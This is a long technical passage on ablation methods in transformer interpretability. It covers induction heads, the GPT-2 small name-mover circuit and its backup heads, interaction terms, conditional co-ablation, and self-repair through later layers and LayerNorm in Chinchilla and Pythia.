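The first layer of this model matters far more than its small single-head terms suggest. A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call V-, K- and Q-composition. In V-composition, the output enters the later head's value vectors and changes what information the head moves. In K- and Q-composition, it enters the keys or queries and changes where the head attends. Because the experimenter forces the recorded patterns on every head, each head attends to the same positions whatever the procedure removes from the stream. Keys and queries therefore have no effect on the run, and the losses reflect only changes in the values.

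Induction heads, which need an earlier head to mark each position with the token before it, show how much this can hide. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, ends with a second "Mrs". For simplicity, assume each word is one token. The earlier head's mark at "Dursley" becomes part of the induction head's key there and matches the query from the second "Mrs", so this is K-composition.

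If we remove the first layer's output but keep the recorded attention patterns, the induction head still attends to "Dursley", because its pattern was recorded when the mark was present. It can also still copy the word, which was in the stream from the start as part of the embedding. The model therefore still makes the same prediction, and the first-layer head seems unnecessary. But if we recomputed the patterns, the induction head would find no match. When that happens, induction heads usually attend to the first token of the text and contribute nothing.

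Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their result "says nothing about Q- and K-Composition" and that variants of the procedure could isolate either one. Their account of the model depends on K-composition, since the first-layer head mainly affects where the induction heads attend.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a more direct test of this steering in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The group trained its own two-layer attention-only models, which also developed a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. They then replaced a head's learned attention scores with scores from a simple rule, and measured how much of the loss difference caused by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, always attending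 to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing the rule to match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

Steering also matters in larger models. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces it in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The paper builds a graph in which each edge represents the direct causal effect of an earlier head on a later head's attention scores. An experimenter who freezes the attention patterns can't see these effects.

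### Removing induction heads

An induction head helps a model use earlier text, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues asked how much of this ability comes from induction heads. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and its average loss on the 500th. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should predict the later token better.

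*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* identified induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown to the model twice. On the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one on the first pass and raises that token's logit. Random sequences rule out heads that merely attend to words likely to come next in ordinary language.

The first evidence came from tracking 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the difference between the two losses rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms) and stayed near that level for the rest of training. One-layer models, which cannot build ordinary induction heads, never showed a comparable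 rise. But something else that formed at the same time could have caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues used ablation to test this.

Olsson and colleagues zeroed attention heads one at a time in small models with one to six layers, some with MLP blocks and some without. For each removal they recorded the losses on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, and they repeated the measurements on snapshots saved throughout training. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations in all. A full ablation removes a head's output and lets all later heads recompute their attention patterns. They reported "pattern-preserving" ablations instead, which remove the output but force every later head to keep its pattern from the ordinary run.

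A pattern-preserving ablation removes every value path through one head, whatever the path's length, while the 2021 procedure removes all paths of one length, whichever heads they pass through. In the two-number model above, a pattern-preserving ablation of head 1 removes both its own term of 0.5 and the virtual head's 0.2. The 2021 procedure can remove the 0.2 alone.

In the small attention-only models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, almost all of which appeared to come from these heads. This held from the period when the heads formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning.

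That increase comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a loss of 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, giving a score of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary grammar might raise the losses to 4.3 and 3.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but its score is 0.5. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from earlier text. When an ablation makes the model worse at using general knowledge, earlier text can improve its predictions more.

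Olsson and colleagues also used the ablations for a more specific test that avoids this difficulty. For each of 10,000 tokens, they recorded how the model's loss changed during the part of training when induction heads formed. Some predictions improved, mostly those of words that repeat an earlier sequence. Others got worse. For example, the model became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley". They then compared these changes with those caused by removing each head. If a head is responsible for the transition, removing it should undo the changes token by token, including the harmful ones. Induction heads generally fitted this description, but so did one head in the six-layer attention-only model that was not an induction head, and they could not say what it does.

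Freezing the patterns influenced which heads received the credit. The previous-token heads that steer induction heads kept that influence even when the experimenters zeroed them, so these ablations measure what the induction heads copy and leave out how they find it. An experiment with a modified architecture fills part of the gap. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each head could blend the key at position j with the key just before it:

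new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. The blended key lets a head recognise what came before a token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual. This supports the idea that access to the preceding token is what ordinary one-layer models lack. The experiment tests what a network can learn, but does not measure how much any existing model relies on its previous-token heads.

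### Why the case is weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence, combining the ablations with their other arguments:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

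Attention-only models get the top grade because of path expansion. The direct path depends only on the current token, so any in-context learning has to come from terms that contain at least one head. With the attention patterns frozen, these terms add up, apart from the rescaling by LayerNorm. Zeroing a head therefore subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it, and nothing later in the model can respond in an unexpected way.

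MLP blocks break this equivalence because they are non-linear. Olsson and colleagues describe two ways an ablation could then mislead. Removing a head might shift an MLP block's typical input so far that some of its neurons stop working properly, which would make the head look more important than it is, even if it supplied no useful information about the text. Alternatively, an MLP block might work reasonably well with either of two heads, so removing one at a time would make both look less important than they are. Freezing attention patterns prevents neither problem, since the MLP blocks still recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

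The results in small models with MLPs were broadly similar to those in models without MLPs, but less tidy. No heads in the four-layer model stood out as clearly as some did in the other models. In the six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads increased in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no explanation for either result. They concluded from the ablations that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these models, but considered the evidence that these heads are its main source only suggestive.

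Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, mainly because of the computation required. A bigger model takes longer to run and has more heads to remove. They estimate that the computation for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters N as N^1.33. In their own series of large models, it would have grown even faster. The smallest has 13 million parameters and 32 heads, while the largest has a thousand times as many parameters and 1,600 heads, so testing each head once would take roughly 50,000 times as much computation in the largest model.

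The argument for large models therefore relied on the timing of the transition and on examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the strict test on random tokens but also matched more abstract patterns. When the model translated a sentence, one of these heads attended to the next word to be translated. Such examples show that induction heads can do more than copy literally, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues thought the strongest competing explanation was that larger models form many other combinations of heads during the transition, which could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

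Crosbie and Shutova later ran ablations at this scale in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, language models with MLP blocks and 8 and 20 billion parameters, and tested how well the models could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. On abstract pattern recognition, removing even a small share of the induction heads lowered performance by up to about 32%, to near chance. This is causal evidence, previously missing for large models, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. It does not show whether they produce most of the in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured, because learning a task from a few examples is a narrower ability than predicting the 500th token of an ordinary text better than the 50th.

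## Name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and their backups

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time, which did not show whether the heads that seemed not to matter were idle or whether other heads could replace them. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, contains a well-studied case of replacement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model picks the right name to finish a sentence. They found three heads that copy the name to the output. When they ablated all three, the model still chose the right name almost as clearly as before.

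### How the model finds the right name

The task, indirect object identification, is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

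To find the heads that carry out this rule, Wang and colleagues developed a technique called path patching and worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a prompt, replaced one head's output with the one it gives when three unrelated names fill the same sentence, and held all other heads at their ordinary outputs. Only the MLP blocks and LayerNorm could respond. If the logit difference fell, the head affected the answer without going through another head. The test picked out three heads in layers 9 and 10. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence what these three attend to, and continued in this way towards the first layer. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

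| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that marked word and signal a repetition too |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name-movers away from "John" |
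| Name-mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over from the name-movers when an experimenter ablates them |

The S-inhibition heads could work by telling the name-movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which one signal or both were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to

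2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the word signal is right, unrelated or reversed. Position therefore matters more than the word itself. The induction heads supply part of the position signal here, although researchers had known them for predicting the next token of a repeated sequence. Knowing what a head does on one kind of text did not reveal its job on another.

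If GPT-2 small relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole with mean ablation, because zeroing heads had given noisy results. Every prompt in the task repeats a name, so a duplicate token head's average output over those prompts would still indicate that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They also averaged separately for each template, since a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another.

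The faithfulness test compares the average logit difference when only the circuit's 26 heads work normally with the average when all heads do. The difference was 3.10 with the circuit alone and 3.56 with all heads, so the circuit reached 87% of the full value. However, the experimenters left all MLP blocks in place, and the model fails at the task if they ablate every MLP block after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

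A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name-movers, and its logit difference came within about 0.1 of the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, it was at least as good as the circuit of 26. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage:

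|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C

If K is the set of three name-movers, for example, removing it leaves the 13-head circuit with no heads to copy the name, while the full model still has its backups. The resulting gap between the two is large, which shows that the circuit omits the backups.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. For random subsets and whole classes of heads, the gaps were small for the 26-head circuit and much larger for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues then built up subsets one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, and the gaps were about equally large for both circuits. Strictly speaking, the 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete. The subsets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could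 not explain them.

The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes heads it doesn't need. A head v passes if ablating it changes the result after some set K of other heads has already been ablated. The test uses K because a backup head may do little until the heads it replaces are removed. Every head passed, but ablating some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

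### What happens when the name-movers are gone

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking for name-movers they had missed. They ablated the three they knew of and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now wrote the right name. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the original name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

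Wang and colleagues suspected, though they had no direct evidence, that the backups came from dropout. This training method randomly switches off parts of a network, which trains the network to work without them.

Gong and colleagues later measured the hand-over on 96 prompts built from one template. They zeroed the three name-movers and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

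| | Ordinary run | Name-movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| The model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The small remainder in each column comes from parts of the model other than heads. The name-movers had contributed almost as much as the entire logit difference, yet zeroing them lowered it by only 0.28. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so the eight labelled backups account for only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably comes from the two negative name-movers. Wang and colleagues had found that both did less harm after the ablation, and that one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (written 10.7), even began to help.

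The backups also look unimportant if one removes them while the name-movers still work. Only removing both groups shows how much the model depends on them together:

| Heads zeroed | Losses from zeroing each head alone, added up | Loss from zeroing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Gong and colleagues report that removing all eleven heads together causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single losses. This joint loss is 2.2 times the combined loss from the two group removals, which is 0.58. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the original logit difference.

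### Redundancy and the interaction term

Suppose components A and B can each supply a name, and the model scores 1 if at least one of them does and 0 otherwise. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The interaction term measures this discrepancy. If δ stands for the loss caused by a removal, then

I(A,B) = δ(A and B) − δ(A) − δ(B)

which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the example. If the two components simply add their contributions, the term is 0. If the model needs both at once, removing either already destroys the score, and the term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For the name-movers and the backups as groups, Gong and colleagues' figures give 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

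Gradients are no better than single removals at detecting backups. Let q be 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and let b be the activation of a perfect backup. The model's score is q + (1 − q)b. Its slope with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero in the intact model. Gong and colleagues use this construction to prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. No measure computed from only these three quantities can distinguish the two.

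Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in a circuit into OR, AND and ADDER gates, corresponding to these three cases. They compare two kinds of intervention. One starts from an ordinary run and ablates a component. The other starts from a run on an altered prompt, where the model lacks the relevant information, and restores one component to its ordinary value. In the toy model, with ADDER components that contribute 0.5 each, the two interventions give:

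| Gate | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating both | Gain from restoring A alone | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating one input at a time misses the inputs of an OR gate, and restoring one input at a time misses those of an AND gate. A search that deletes connections one by one removes the first branch of an OR gate it tests, because the output doesn't change, and then keeps the second. The circuit it returns therefore depends on the order of the search, which helps explain why repeated searches often return different circuits for the same behaviour.

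Chen and colleagues propose running both searches. They classify a connection as OR if only restoration finds it, AND if only ablation finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. Removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt performance on the task more than removing a circuit of equal size found by ablation alone. The two kinds of circuit performed about equally well when run alone, as expected if one branch of each OR gate is enough. If one search returns more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabeled, so Chen and colleagues kept the number of connections equal.

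### Interactions among the real heads

Real heads seldom behave exactly like logic gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both interventions for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names for the altered prompt. For each head,

loss from ablating = gain from restoring + interaction with the rest of the model

Restoring a head and ablating it can have effects of very different sizes, as they did for head 9.9, one of the three name-movers. Restoring it alone raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because an interaction of −2.281 offset most of the effect of restoring it. It ranked twelfth by ablation effect.

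Restoration, too, can miss heads that matter. The nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads all ranked among the top 26 by ablation, but only one of them did by restoration. The altered prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring a signal about one has little effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if everything after the head responds linearly, and that it shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. When they only swapped the two names, the rankings by ablation and by restoration had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. However, closely matched prompts hide parts of the circuit. With swapped names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by ablation.

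Of the four backup heads that most resemble name-movers, three (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same ablation effect whether or not the name-movers were present. The clearest growth was in 10.2, one of the two backups that copy both names, where the loss from ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-movers were removed. Head 11.2 hurt the task by 0.36 with the name-movers present and helped it by 0.24 without them. Copying the right name and contributing more when other heads are removed are therefore separate properties, and some heads labeled "backup" have only one of them.

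A positive interaction term is also weaker evidence of redundancy than the OR example suggests. Each S-inhibition head has a positive interaction with each negative name-mover, although they do different jobs. The interaction is positive because the negative name-movers do less harm when the S-inhibition signal is missing. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, halves the harm they do. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) mapped all 325 pairs of the 26 heads with a different measure and classed these pairs as redundant on average. To show that one head can replace another, a researcher also has to check what each head writes.

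Interactions between heads can make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

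### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, but a researcher who already knows one group can search for its backups directly. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. They start with a primary set S, here the three name-movers, and score each of the other 141 heads as follows:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
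2. Ablate the whole of S and record the new logits as a second baseline.
3. Ablate the head together with S and record how the logits change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A head that gains importance once S is gone gets a positive score. To measure the size of a change v, Gong and colleagues use

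E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability of token i in the ordinary run and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count most, and a shift that raises all logits equally counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities as they were. The measure ignores direction, so a head that becomes more harmful after the ablation would also score highly.

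The subtraction captures a candidate's interactions with every combination of heads in the primary set S. With three name-movers, the candidate can interact with each one, with each pair and with all three at once, which makes seven interaction terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all seven. Measuring the terms separately would take many more runs as S grows, but the method needs only two runs per candidate, whatever the size of S.

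They checked the resulting ranking against Wang and colleagues' eight backups. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after the name-movers are gone, without subtracting | 0.758 |
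| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. The gradient method reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues used it to take the same difference. The result also held when they replaced the heads' outputs with averages or random draws instead of zeros.

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 is less striking for two reasons. First, the gradient method was not given the identities of the name-movers. A method that was given them, and that ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name-movers, reached 0.93 without ablating anything. Second, the labels favour conditional methods, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model. On that list, conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 and single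 ablation 0.444, but the method based on output size again came close, at 0.955.

A ranking with a high AUC can also have heads near the top that aren't labelled as backups. Only four of the eight labelled backups were among the top eight heads. Some of the misses may be due to the labels, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that several labelled backups hardly respond when the name-movers are removed.

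Gong and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would reveal the same heads. They took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular.

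Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads' response protects the answer. After zeroing the name-movers, they froze eight other heads at their outputs from the ordinary run, so that these heads kept their usual contribution but could not increase it. Freezing the labelled backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. These losses confirm that the selected heads take part in the repair. But the size of the loss is a poor guide to which selection is best, because freezing the gradient method's top eight, which included none of the labelled backups, lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

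### Beyond one circuit

The evidence is much weaker outside the name-movers. Gong and colleagues tested four primary sets (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three kinds of prompt each. In each case, they froze each remaining head to measure how much of the repair it carried, then compared this with its conditional score on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for the name-movers and induction heads, and close to zero for the duplicate token heads. The score contains some information about repair in general, but far too little to predict which individual heads will provide it.

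In each of eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, ablating the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by the method did more damage than ablating them with ten random heads. Averaged over model families, however, heads chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as much damage when ablated.

Conditional co-ablation also requires the analyst to supply the set of primary heads. The set need not be complete, since one of the three name-movers in GPT-2 small was enough to reach an AUC of 0.94. Wrong heads do more harm than missing ones, since adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. For a behaviour nobody has studied, the analyst must first find the primary heads, but strong backups make those heads look unimportant.

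In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement. They compare the problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, but removing it would not have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock would have broken it instead. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, however, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact. Similarly, the researchers hold later heads at their ordinary outputs while ablating earlier ones. Under the usual scoring method, the backups scored 0.74 and the name-movers 0.14. With later heads held in place, the name-movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

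Since an analyst rarely knows which heads to hold in place, the paper's method learns which sets of heads to ablate together. It draws sets at random, favours those whose joint removal does the most damage, and gradually makes the sets smaller. Holding later heads in place helped this search little, and made the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the search scored 0.65 on how thoroughly removing its top-ranked heads destroyed the behaviour, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by ablating them one at a time.

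## Self-repair in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a much larger model, a 32-layer member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. Before this, the backup heads could have been peculiar to one small model and one kind of sentence, or a product of dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspected. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from the Chinchilla model, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost, but they concede that the name exaggerates, since the ablated model usually recovers only part of the loss.

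### Two measures that should have agreed

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which a model should continue with "baseball". At the last token of each prompt, they measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer and each MLP block on the logit of the model's top answer, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. They measured the total effect with resample ablation, averaging over 15 alternative prompts because the result varied a lot between replacements.

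On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer adds to the answer and also takes away information that later layers may need, which should make those layers work worse. The two measures also correlated poorly except near the end of the model, where few layers remain to respond. The earliest layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected if they mainly supply information to later layers.

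### Where the missing loss went

To find out what made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect in an ordinary run, then again with one layer ablated. Apart from the final rescaling, any change in the logits must come through some layer's direct effect, so comparing the two sets of measurements shows which layers responded.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the top answer than it had before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the ordinary run, many of the late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the top answer, an effect the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these blocks lowered it less.

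They illustrate the two responses with a small model in which an input u sets a component x = u, and a later component f adds to it:

y = x + f(x, u)

If f = −x, the later component cancels x, and y is always 0. In the other case, f is 0 when x = u but becomes u if an experimenter sets x to 0, so y is u either way. Setting x to 0 doesn't change y in either model, although the direct effect of x is u in both. The total effect alone therefore can't distinguish a component whose contribution is always cancelled from one that has a perfect replacement.

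McGrath and colleagues then repeated the ablations for every layer and prompt and added up the responses of all later layers. Responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by about 0.6. The size of the loss best predicted the size of the response at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance, although the share of the loss restored was smaller than that. Attention layers supplied more of the response when the ablated layer was early, and by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP blocks that erased less than usual.

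*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on depth in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers made up for the loss of a layer in the middle or towards the end, but not for the loss of an early one.

These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it in models such as GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Mary and John task increased the self-repair of name-mover head 9.9. The paper suggested dropout as part of the reason but did not test this.

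The layer readings follow only one token's logit, but layer 18 may also have written information that later layers use for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues could not tell from these readings whether layer 20 replaced that information too or only restored the answer's logit.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, and up to a million tokens from The Pile, the collection of text on which those models were trained. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and followed the logit of the word that actually came next. They computed self-repair as Δlogit − ΔDE, the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which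 they measured with the original divisor. For a head that loses a direct effect of 0.5, the possible results are:

| ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components work worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair. If the head originally lowered the right word's logit, the signs reverse, and negative values indicate repair.

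Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Llama and Pythia models of several sizes showed self-repair, though on average it was incomplete.

For two heads in Pythia-410M that looked well repaired on average, the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model gave the right word a higher score without the head. Another head, in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how far the logit fell when the head was removed, which suggests that the loss was almost fully repaired. An average such as "later layers restore 70% of the loss" can therefore be useless for predicting what will happen on a given token.

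### Rescaling by LayerNorm

In the Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP block read the same input and run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating these heads still led to self-repair, which means LayerNorm alone can produce it.

Let r be the final stream, S the number by which LayerNorm divides it, and w the unembedding weights for the right word. The logit is then r·w/S. Suppose that ablating a head in the last layer changes its output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is

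(r + ΔH)·w/S′ = (S/S′)·(r·w/S) + (S/S′)·(ΔH·w/S)

The first bracket on the right is the old logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

If the divisor stays the same, S/S′ is 1 and the logit falls by exactly the lost direct effect. If the divisor shrinks by even a little, everything left in the stream counts for more. Take a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 and a ΔDE of −0.3:

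Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.3) = 0.300 − 0.306 = −0.006

The head's contribution is gone, yet the logit has barely moved, and no other component has changed its output.

The divisor is proportional to the length of the stream, once the mean of its entries has been subtracted. Write the stream as h + o, where h is the head's output and o is everything else. Zeroing the head shortens the stream whenever

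|h|² + 2(h·o) > 0

This holds unless h points fairly strongly against the rest. A head with a large direct effect usually points the same way as other components that favour the same word, so removing it shortens the stream considerably. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector of similar length, which partly makes up for the lost length.

Rushing and Nanda's measurements on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M are consistent with this. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S′ exceeded 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right word's logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

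Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from LayerNorm, but the number is sensitive to how they calculated it. They averaged LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, counting shares below 0 as 0 and shares above 100% as 100%. Two tokens with shares of −50% and 50% would therefore average 25% instead of 0. Without this clipping, extreme values from a few tokens with tiny direct effects dominated the average. They point out that the same average could arise if LayerNorm repaired more than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. They treat the 30% figure as a sign that LayerNorm does contribute to self-repair and that its contribution is not negligible.

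The share also depends on the metric. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it changes the gap between two words' logits in proportion to the size of that gap. In the example above, LayerNorm repaired 0.294 of the 0.3 logits lost. If the ablation had instead removed 0.3 from a logit difference of 3.5 between two names, the same rescaling would have repaired only 0.064. This probably helps explain why studies based on differences find a smaller role for LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the gap between "true" and "false" answers, attribute to LayerNorm at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

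### Freezing or removing LayerNorm

An experimenter can prevent this kind of repair during the ablation by keeping the divisor at its value from the ordinary run. When Gong and colleagues did this in their search for backup heads, the backups stood out more.

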